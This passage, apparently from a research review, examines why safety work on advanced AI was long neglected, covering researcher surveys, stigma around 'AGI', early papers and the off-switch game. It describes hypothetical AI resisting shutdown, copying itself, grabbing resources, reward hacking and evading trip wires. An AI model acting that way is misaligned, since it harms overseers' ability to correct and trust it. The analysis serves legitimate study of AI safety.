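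The machine learning researcher David Duvenaud talked more openly about reputation. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), he guessed that status was his own strongest motive. He also thought some people stayed out of AI safety "because it's so obscure right now". Obscurity is a weaker obstacle than a taboo, since researchers can overlook an obscure subject without anyone disapproving of it. But it can have much the same effect on someone choosing a topic partly for status.

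Duvenaud expected safety to become a high-status subject and was not looking forward to it, because he thought fields drift once people join them for prestige. Among his colleagues, safety was already "definitely entering the mainstream". He thought some people were deliberately conflating safety with more ordinary problems, such as building a robot nanny that won't hurt a child.

He also described safety work he had abandoned. He and his collaborators would identify a problem, realise they could only describe it and demonstrate it in a toy world, and then find the result so obvious that they gave up halfway. One such problem was how a program should learn what people want from what they do, given that people make mistakes. A program that ignores mistakes might conclude that a driver who crashed wanted to crash. Almost every time, he said, somebody else wrote the same paper and it turned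 out to be a valuable contribution.

This is a clear case of lost or delayed safety work that Duvenaud wanted to do. His stated reason was that the result felt trivial, and he did not mention fear of ridicule. But he was not a typical ML researcher. He called himself a "hanger-on" to the AI safety world and estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on safety research. Someone with weaker ties to that world might have worried more about what colleagues would think.

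### Did researchers misjudge their colleagues?

If pluralistic ignorance kept researchers quiet, we would expect them to have underestimated how many of their colleagues cared about AGI. Michael and colleagues found no such underestimate among language researchers in 2022, although the same respondents greatly overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling.

But this contrast is less impressive than it looks, because it could have arisen even if respondents knew nothing about their colleagues' views. Respondents made their predictions by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and someone with no idea what colleagues thought might well have chosen the middle one. If everybody had done that, the average guess would have been 50% on every question, which is close to the true figure for AGI (58%) and far from the one for scaling (17%). Michael and colleagues mention this tendency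 to choose the middle range as a possible cause of the errors they found.

Their other results help to show how serious the problem is:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
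| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

Three of these guesses are close to half, as one would expect from people who don't know. The exception is the guess about explainable models, where opinion was evenly divided but respondents thought the critics were a clear minority. They also underestimated support for two statements on the need for linguistic theory and expert-designed assumptions. About half agreed with each, but the average guesses were 12 to 19 points lower. So respondents did sometimes underestimate how many of their colleagues held a view, and if they had thought of interest in AGI as a fringe position, the survey would probably have detected it. This is moderately good evidence against pluralistic ignorance in this community.

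Knowing what colleagues think can also be discouraging. Suppose, for illustration, that a conference assigns a paper three reviewers at random from a community in which 58% consider AGI a priority. The chance that all three do is:

$$0.58^3 \approx 0.20$$

So about four times in five, at least one reviewer would not consider the topic a priority. That reviewer might still accept the paper, but a student who needs publications could reasonably choose a safer subject. This would not be pluralistic ignorance, because the student would not be misjudging anyone's views, nor would it be a vocabulary taboo, because the reviewer's doubts would be about the topic's importance.

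*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a later AI Impacts survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. A subset of 671 said how far they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. Only 10% answered "a lot", while 44% answered "not much". Few felt isolated in their views on timing, but the question did not cover danger. ChatGPT had also made the subject a normal topic of conversation by then, so the result is weak evidence about earlier years.

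### Did the term "AGI" put people off?

In the language researchers' survey, 73% of respondents agreed that automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nearly a third of that group, or 23% of all respondents, disagreed that AGI should be a significant priority for their field.

The word "AGI" could explain this, since it appeared in the statement about priorities but not in the one about social change, which used only "AI" and "ML". But the statements also differed in subject. The one about social change concerned what could plausibly happen, which is a low bar, while the one about priorities concerned what language researchers ought to work on. A respondent might expect many narrow systems to transform the economy without any of them being general. Another might expect AGI but think that economists or governments should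 deal with it. Isolating the effect of the word would have required giving half the respondents the priorities statement with a phrase such as "very general AI systems" in place of "AGI".

Michael and colleagues concluded from the 23% only that researchers could discuss the large-scale effects of their work without getting drawn into the debate about AGI. They also warned that some respondents may have answered partly to signal that they accepted or rejected a camp they associated with a statement. The term "AGI" was associated with one such camp.

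Other answers fit disbelief better. Of those who considered AGI a priority, 74% thought that recent work was a significant step towards it, compared with 37% of those who did not consider it a priority. Opinion on progress towards AGI also correlated with opinion on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The correlation was 0.42, the second strongest between questions in different parts of the survey. Simple dislike of a word would not explain that link, though loyalty to rival camps might explain some of it.

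The survey also included a statement about catastrophe that did not mention AGI. About 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Several who disagreed said they would have accepted a milder comparison. Others objected to the wording because it implied that AI systems make decisions, not because it sounded unserious. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field (53%). Concern about very large harm therefore extended beyond the researchers who liked to talk about AGI.

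Wording can change answers a great deal even without a disreputable term. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two definitions describe almost the same situation. The labour questions followed several about particular jobs, which may have made people more cautious, but Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap.

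Even the form of the question changed researchers' forecasts. Those asked how probable high-level machine intelligence was by given years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those asked when it would reach given probabilities put it 17 years away. A difference between answers about "AGI" and answers about a substitute term would therefore not by itself be evidence of stigma, because people might have understood the two questions differently.

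Gates also tested different ways of presenting the risk. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), a small pilot survey, ML researchers rated readings by how much they liked, agreed with and learned from them. They preferred a series of posts by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt and tended not to like pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who were both from outside academic machine learning. An essay by Samuel Bowman, one of the language researchers behind the 2022 survey, also did well, although its title included "AI Safety Concerns".

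The ranking suggests that presentation affected how researchers received the subject. It can't show that vocabulary was the reason, because the readings also differed in author and argument. The organisers thought a writer's perceived expertise in the field was important. Consistent with this, Krueger's colleagues had dismissed Stuart Russell partly because he came from a rival school of AI.

### Important, difficult and not especially worth working on

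Grace and colleagues' survey was the third in a series that AI Impacts began in 2016. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. That share had risen since 2016 but only slightly since 2022, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT and the public statement on extinction.

The question's definition of "safety research" included policy research and work on making present-day systems easier to interpret, as well as research on long-term existential risk, so the apparent support was not specific to long-term risk. Grace and colleagues showed some respondents an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models, and found no significant difference in the answers. Both versions used the term "AI safety", so the comparison tested the effect of how broad the subject sounded and could not show whether the term itself put anyone off. A respondent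 could also want society to spend more on safety without wanting to do the research personally.

Survey respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will carry out a request literally, even if the result is not what the person wanted. A majority said this pointed to a very important problem (41%) or one of the most important in the field (13%). A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

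People who thought AGI was distant, or who saw no good way to start, could easily give that combination of answers. The 25 people in Gates's interviews who accepted the argument but declined the work reacted similarly. Fear of what colleagues would think explains the answers less well, because they were anonymous and the summary described an idea rather than a label.

One result does suggest that being associated with worried people could hurt a researcher's standing. About 55% of respondents thought that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet in the same survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The two figures add up to 113%, so if both samples represent the same population, at least one researcher in eight held both views. These researchers took the danger fairly seriously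 but thought that most other people worried about it for bad reasons. They might well have avoided the language of people they considered misinformed. Krueger similarly describes a field that was too quick to attribute the worry to ignorance.

Only 15% of the researchers the survey reached took part, which is its main weakness. Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague and offered $50 to reduce the risk that only interested people would answer, and they found no sign of a large bias. But some sceptics, such as Thomas Dietterich, still dropped out once they saw the questions.

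### How much room this leaves for fear of the word

A word can put researchers off a subject only if they know of the subject, take it seriously and would otherwise want to work on it. Gates's figures suggest that few people met all three conditions in early 2022. About 25 of the 97 interviewees had both heard of alignment and accepted the argument for it. Of the 51 whose answers about working on it could be classified, 13 were interested but not already involved, and most of those wanted information or a better-defined question. The only condition they named that could include worries about reputation was "incentives", which could equally mean money or publications.

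Ignorance and the lack of a workable problem explain why this generation stayed away better than fear of a taboo word does. Disagreement was also common, especially about how soon AGI would come and whether ordinary engineering would make it safe. Some people may have hidden their fear of the word even in private interviews, and some who said the problem was not theirs may have been making a polite excuse.

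These studies are much less informative about earlier decades because they reached people who were publishing in machine learning between 2016 and 2023, most of them in 2022 or 2023. Gates's interviews with researchers from NeurIPS 2021, for example, would have missed anyone who left the field in 2005 because colleagues laughed at the idea of AGI.

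## Did safety work disappear, or continue under other names?

For the years before 2015, published papers are better evidence than interviews because they have dates and don't depend on memory. They show that researchers were already writing about how to control very capable machines, though mostly in places where machine learning researchers would not have looked. From about 2015, some of the same problems began to appear at mainstream conferences under new names, though the new versions covered only parts of them.

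### What existed before 2015

One early paper presented safety work openly at a mainstream venue, the AAAI's main conference. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how software agents could carry out orders without doing harm. They took the title from a rule by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov and added the subtitle "a call to arms". The link to science fiction evidently didn't prevent publication, even in AI's lean years, and the National Science Foundation and the US Navy's research office helped to fund the work.

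In Weld and Etzioni's modest examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway, and a program told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of rule to prevent this. A "dont-disturb" rule specifies a condition that the agent must never disturb, even under orders. A "restore" rule requires the agent to put things back afterwards, unless that conflicts with the order. If deleting a file would break a dont-disturb rule, the program looks for a way to avoid the violation, such as copying the file to tape first. If it can't find one, it doesn't delete the file.

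The method assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about its surroundings and that nothing else changed them. Weld and Etzioni had in mind the agents people were starting to deploy, not machines smarter than their owners. Seven years later, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) answered their call directly in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, at a workshop on intelligent agents.

The best-known early argument about much more capable machines appeared elsewhere, in the February 2008 proceedings of the first AGI conference, which Goertzel's circle organised in Memphis. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted these tendencies.

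Omohundro's argument about AI drives met with hostility from some audiences. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled people standing up at his lectures, red in the face, and screaming that "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Others told him that the argument applied only to evolved systems, or only to systems built on logic. These objections were to the argument rather than its vocabulary. The one possible exception is the complaint that he was anthropomorphising, which the word "drives" may have prompted.

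Shane Legg's doctoral thesis had a more provocative title, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), and a Swiss university accepted it. The thesis is a mathematical study of ideal agents that can learn to do well in many different environments. Legg then got a research post at University College London's Gatsby unit, which studies computational neuroscience. An event listing from that time, Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence*, advertised a talk that Legg would end by asking whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. So the term "super intelligence" did not keep him from getting a doctorate or his next job, although he remembers people who talked about AGI in those years as the lunatic fringe. His examiners were sympathetic, however. According to USI's notice of the defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the committee included his adviser, Marcus Hutter, whose own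 theory was the subject of the thesis.

The Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, often published its own papers. A bibliography in EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* lists the institute as the publisher of Carl Shulman's 2010 paper on Omohundro's drives and catastrophic risk. That year, Stuart Armstrong released "Utility Indifference" as an Oxford technical report. It was an early attempt to make a machine indifferent to human intervention.

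Papers that appeared only as technical reports may have been excluded from conferences, or the institute that produced them may have seldom submitted to conferences. There seems to be no public record of which papers it submitted and what reviewers replied.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* surveyed this literature with more than 250 references, and a version appeared in 2014 in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal. Of all these works, only Weld and Etzioni's reached the main programme of a leading AI conference. The subject had not disappeared, but a student who read only the NeurIPS proceedings would hardly have known about it.

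### From "Friendly AI" to "robustness"

The names changed quickly after 2013, when MIRI was still using "Friendly AI". In January 2015, the month of the "robust and beneficial" open letter, MIRI researchers presented the paper "Corrigibility" at an AAAI workshop. A corrigible machine cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. In 2016 a Berkeley group that included Stuart Russell presented work at NeurIPS on what it called the "value alignment problem".

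Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, compared the research agendas of several organisations and matched up the problems. Several later agendas, they wrote, tried to bring the sometimes "lofty" problems of AGI down to concrete machine learning ones. In an agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, they found that the connection to AGI had "all but vanished". Some of their matches are:

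| Question | MIRI's term | Term in another agenda |
|---|---|---|
| How do we give a system the right goals? | Value specification | Reward gaming, negative side effects (DeepMind, OpenAI) |
| Will it keep the goals its designers gave it? | Highly reliable agent design | Self-modification (DeepMind) |
| Will it cooperate when people try to fix a mistake? | Error-tolerant design, corrigibility | Safe interruptibility (DeepMind) |
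| Can people understand its decisions? | Informed oversight | Explainable decisions (Berkeley) |

The terms match only loosely. Research on safe interruptibility, for example, concerns whether a program can still learn its task properly if people keep interrupting it, while corrigibility concerns whether a machine would try to stop them from interrupting. A researcher could solve the first problem completely and make little progress on the second.

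Nor did the machine learning community impose all the new names on a reluctant MIRI, which wrote one of the machine learning agendas itself.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The most influential translation was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). It presented the subject as the prevention of accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Engineers in every field worry about accidents, so a reader could accept this definition without having any opinion about AGI.

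"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned superintelligence only to set it aside. It noted that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, but argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that doing so could lead to needless speculation that lacked precision. It did not call the scenarios impossible. It said the same basic problems were likely to become more important as AI advanced, and that it was prudent to develop an approach to safety that would stay relevant as systems grew more powerful.

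The paper explains its five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** nobody has time to inspect every job thoroughly, so it has to learn from cheaper signals, such as whether any dirt is visible.
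- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in one kind of building and does something dangerous in another.

Reward hacking is the problem most clearly connected to highly capable systems. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that if a person supplies the reward, the machine may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get more of it. They suggested planting deliberate weaknesses as "trip wires" to catch a cheating system, but warned that a capable enough one might detect and avoid them. Scalable oversight also gets harder as machines become more capable, because their work may be too advanced for anyone to judge, though the paper mainly discussed how much human time oversight takes. Side effects matter more as a machine gains influence over its surroundings, and the paper's discussion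 of them cites research on keeping a machine from blocking its own shutdown.

Safe exploration and distributional shift also apply to powerful systems, but both already had a sizeable literature, and a researcher could work on either for an entire career without thinking about superintelligence.

The vase example poses much the same problem as the steamroller on the highway. Near the end of their paper, Amodei and colleagues cited Weld and Etzioni's as a call for safety work made more than 20 years earlier. The problem had already been presented at a major conference, in work supported by public money, yet it had to be introduced again. A taboo on talk of AGI can't explain why, because Weld and Etzioni had not talked about AGI.

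The 2016 paper also engaged in what Gieryn called boundary-work. Under "related efforts", it placed MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in a "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own, though it acknowledged that MIRI had studied some of the same issues. The separation was not very strict in practice. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme, and the paper thanked Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever and David Krueger, among others, for detailed comments. All three have since described how badly researchers once received talk of AGI or extinction.

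So the paper's caution probably came from people who knew the older literature and the reaction to it. They may have chosen milder language to win over their colleagues, or because they believed, as they wrote, that practical examples make for better discussion, or quite possibly for both reasons.

### A machine that resists being switched off

The same problem can look very different in the two vocabularies. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk in Memphis, Omohundro (2009) asked the audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot chooses whichever actions best serve that goal. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen is very bad by its own standards, and it will try to prevent being turned off.

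The argument doesn't assume a survival instinct, and Omohundro thought it held whether the robot ran on neural networks, logic or anything else. By the same reasoning, he said, the robot would copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, behaving like a "sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Russell later used an everyday example in Scientific American, in which a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

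*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models mathematically whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can take an action immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is, so the action's value to the human, *U*, is uncertain.

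Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the average result is:

$$E[U] = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the human knows *U*, the human will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

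The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational human, waiting for the human to decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes the action could turn out either good or bad.

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, and it has a reason to disable the switch if the human might make a mistake. Omohundro's chess player is in this position. The theorem therefore identified an assumption that his argument depends on and showed what changes without it, but didn't refute the argument.

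Human error weakens the result. Suppose the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth:

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1 - p) - 0.4 \times 10 \times p = 6 - 10p$$

This beats acting at once only if *p* is below 0.4, the robot's estimate of the chance that its action is bad. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would wait only for someone who made mistakes less than 5% of the time. Sometimes we would want the robot not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a very capable machine might be confident in its own judgement and rate ours as unreliable, so the machines that worry people most could have the weakest incentive to wait.

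Restating the argument as a formal game produced a theorem that a mainstream conference would publish. *The Off-Switch Game* appeared at IJCAI in 2017, and its funders included the National Science Foundation. Its assumptions were explicit, so people who had shouted at Omohundro about economics could identify the ones they disagreed with, and other researchers could change them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. That paper grew out of a workshop in a series supported by MIRI, so ideas were moving in both directions between the two communities. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extended the model to cases where the human and the robot have different information.

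It is less clear that milder words contributed much to this. On the first page, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quoted Alan Turing's 1951 warning about machines that think better than we do. They also wrote that their two players could stand for "the human race and the sum total of all AI systems". Reviewers accepted the paper even though it stated the old worry openly, which suggests that a proof mattered more than a respectable name for the problem.

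The model leaves out much of what Omohundro discussed. It has one decision and one human, and the robot can't lie to the human, copy itself or collect resources. The human's choice is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself. They also showed that designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would be of little use. The theorem also doesn't show how to train a neural network to have the right kind of uncertainty.

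### How many safety papers are there?

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. The yearly number more than quadrupled, but the rest of AI research was growing too. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* had reported the same 2% from ETO's first analysis. More recent figures on ETO's *AI safety* page show that American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

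ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. Analysts then wrote rough sorting rules, partly based on keywords, applied them to a larger set, and trained a classifier on the result. The definition is deliberately broad and includes bias, explainability and resistance to bad input data, so most of the 2% may have nothing to do with highly capable systems. But it ordinarily excludes research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not count.

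Two newer counts used narrower definitions and a language model that read every title and abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers three leading machine learning conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and uses a second round of classification to remove papers in which safety was a side issue.

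| Count | Papers examined | Share classed as safety |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | About 2% overall |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 conference papers, 2019–2026 | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Silva | 69,290 conference papers, 2020–2025 | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |

The 2026 figure doesn't include that year's NeurIPS. The two conference counts agree fairly well on the trend, but they used related models, so they may share some errors. Silva also ran a different model on a sample of papers. For 85% of them, the two models agreed on whether safety or ethics was central enough to count, though much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. The steep rise is therefore more certain than the exact percentages.

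Silva avoided keywords because words such as "alignment" have several meanings, which also makes NSF's award database hard to search. Keyword searches also miss relevant papers that use other words, which is the larger problem for anyone looking for relabelled work. For example, a search of titles and abstracts for "AGI", "superintelligence", "AI safety" and "alignment" would miss *The Off-Switch Game*, one of the clearest papers on controlling advanced AI, because its title and abstract contain none of those terms.

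Literature reviews can miss safety research that uses unfamiliar terms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Its systematic search found 112 studies, and a targeted search added seven more, several of which the first search had missed because they used older terminology. Using a language model to screen papers doesn't always solve the problem. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), researchers listed 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and gave a language model only the papers that matched at least one, so a paper with unfamiliar vocabulary would have been excluded before the model could read it.

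These counts all start in 2017 or later, so they can't show how much safety work a taboo prevented in the 1990s or 2000s. A language model could now search the old AAAI and NeurIPS proceedings for papers on safety problems, whatever terms they used. That would find relabelled work if there was any, but it still couldn't measure how much work a taboo prevented.

### Did the new names build a field or divert it?

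The argument that relabelling built a field rests on who joined it. In 2019 the three machine learning conferences accepted nine safety papers, five of which had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 150 out of 954 had such a connection. The method misses some connections, but most of the growth clearly came from people outside the original community. Fewer of them would probably have submitted papers on "Friendly AI".

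The timing makes it hard to credit the new names with most of the growth in safety papers. According to Silva's figures, safety accounted for 0.5% of papers in 2020, four years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had provided respectable terms and a list of experiments to try. The share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. The new terms may have been necessary for that growth, but for years they were not enough to produce it.

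The opposing view is that the new names drew researchers towards whatever was easiest to publish. About 72% of the safety papers in Silva's count are on interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 of the 2,182 (about 1%) are on controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. In the other conference count, which includes 2026 and classifies papers differently, 101 of 2,328 papers (about 4%) are on those topics.

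Silva was surprised to find so little research on catastrophe in the published papers. Silva has no motive to exaggerate this gap on behalf of people worried about superintelligence. The paper mainly argues that AI safety ignores harm to Black communities, and it treats the field's focus on catastrophe as part of the problem.

Some of the gap has innocent explanations. AI companies and non-profits publish much of their work on these topics as reports or blog posts, which the conference counts leave out. Nobody could run realistic experiments on scheming until models were capable of something like it. Interpretability might also be one of the best ways to detect a deceptive system, in which case the researchers who chose it were not diverted.

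But relabelling could plausibly narrow a subject. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) observed that each subfield's models limit what its members treat as "in scope", and that textbooks and advisers pass these limits on. By then AI safety workshops were a regular part of NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. A student who entered the field through one of them would have learned the problems that suited experiments on current systems, and might never have heard of others.

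Critics concerned with present-day harm have also found the new framing too narrow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real cases and looks for difficulties the original framework does not adequately address. A company deploying a faulty product is harder to study than the 2016 paper's example of an office robot that might knock over a vase.

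How much attention a problem lost depended on how well it suited experiments. Reward hacking lost very little, because a program that cheats at a video game is a small but real example of it. MIRI's original programme centred on the theory of how an ideal agent would reason about itself and keep its goals while rewriting its own code, and there was no such example of that. Research of this kind, now usually called "agent foundations", accounts for only 37 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. The number may be small because the work went out of fashion when the names changed, or because it is very hard and few people have ever known how to make progress on it.

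## What else could explain the neglect, and which change came first?

Agent foundations was still a tiny field in 2025, when AGI had become an ordinary topic. Hardly any research is more closely tied to the idea of AGI, so if stigma around the word had been the main obstacle, the field should have recovered as the stigma faded. It hadn't, so something else was probably keeping people away, and the same may be true of advanced-system safety in earlier decades.

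### Too far off to worry about

The simplest alternative explanation is that researchers thought very capable machines were a long way off. Oren Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 paper about the steamroller, tried to document this in 2016, when he was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title given for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 who answered, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

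Etzioni published the result that September and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity, because he considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him as unworried.

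Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger in a survey. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure combines mildly bad outcomes with extinction, so it doesn't mean that half of them feared extinction, though Etzioni's survey could not rule that out.

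Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey could prove, but Etzioni's position is still a plausible explanation of how researchers behaved. Etzioni told the online magazine Inverse that harmful AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, but neither urgent nor imminent. Others had seen too many forecasts fail. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Consider the Most Interesting Recent [Scientific] News?* (2016) saw no scientific reason to expect a sudden and sustained series of breakthroughs, and noted that young enthusiasts had not lived through earlier waves of such predictions in the 1950s, 1960s and 1980s.

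A distant danger can still need early work. In 2019 Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, gave the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody knows how long one would take. In symbols, if *T* is the year the danger arrives and *L* is the number of years needed to prepare, the latest safe year to start is:

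$$S = T - L$$

Believing that AGI is distant justifies waiting only if one also believes that making it safe will be fairly quick, and the survey included no question about that. Someone in 2016 who expected superintelligence in 2066 could wait until 2056 if preparation took 10 years, but only until 2021 if it took 45. Six of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence between 2026 and 2041, which would leave little time to prepare.

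The belief that advanced AI was far off explains a lot of the neglect. It fits what researchers told Gates and other surveyors, and it predicts that interest would rise as machines improved. It does not explain the hostility. Etzioni's article quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and people don't usually talk that way about someone just because they think his dates are too early. Etzioni apologised to Bostrom, who accepted.

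### Nothing to experiment on, or the wrong people asking

Machine learning is largely experimental, and until recently nobody had a very capable machine to experiment on. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" among the standard objections. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, considers the risk very serious, but even he prefers to call doubts about superintelligence "skepticism" rather than denial, because such systems don't exist yet and nobody can test them.

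This explanation accounts well for which kinds of safety work grew, since work on problems that suited experiments grew most. It accounts less well for the missing theory. The off-switch game needed only elementary probability, not a capable robot, so somebody could have written it down in 1995. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or perhaps a theorem about an imaginary robot would have found few readers among researchers who wanted results on data.

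Researchers may also have reacted to who was warning them. Another of Yampolskiy's headings is "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders", and he collected insults from published criticism, among them "crypto-religious", "pseudoscientific" and "AI weenies". But some prominent AI researchers were worried too. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander listed prestigious AI researchers, such as full professors with many highly cited papers, who had made several strong statements about superintelligence or extreme risk. Dafoe and Russell's list of people who had pointed to the risk includes Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, and Minsky led the school that dominated American AI for decades.

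But a false belief can still keep people away, and few machine learning students would have learned about Minsky's worries from their textbooks. After 2014, they would have come across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* instead. In *Book Review*, Alexander compared it with Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He called Bostrom's "unabashedly a weird book", written by a philosopher and full of outrageous scenarios, such as a machine that converts the Earth into computing material. He found Russell's "bizarrely normal", but when he reread it, he saw that the strange parts were all still there. Russell had built up to them through Facebook, self-driving cars and an imaginary robot butler.

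Both books discuss superintelligence under that name, so the word can't explain why they struck Alexander differently. Russell's credentials and tone probably do, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because he also argued for a weaker claim that did not depend on machines improving themselves very suddenly. Alexander was also a sympathetic reader from outside the field, whereas Krueger's colleagues in deep learning had dismissed Russell several years earlier despite his credentials.

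Reluctance to be associated with people like Bostrom is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from a vocabulary taboo. A student who avoided "superintelligence" so as not to sound like Bostrom was avoiding both the word and the people who used it, and may not have known which mattered more.

### Careers and more urgent harms

Two critiques of AGI talk, both by AI researchers, also describe what the field rewards. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, write that academic publishing in AI largely favours performance, efficiency and quantitative evidence. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, criticise "SOTA-chasing", the pursuit of state-of-the-art scores on popular benchmarks. They say it persists because it brings money and reputation, although the scores are often a poor guide to how a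 model will perform in use.

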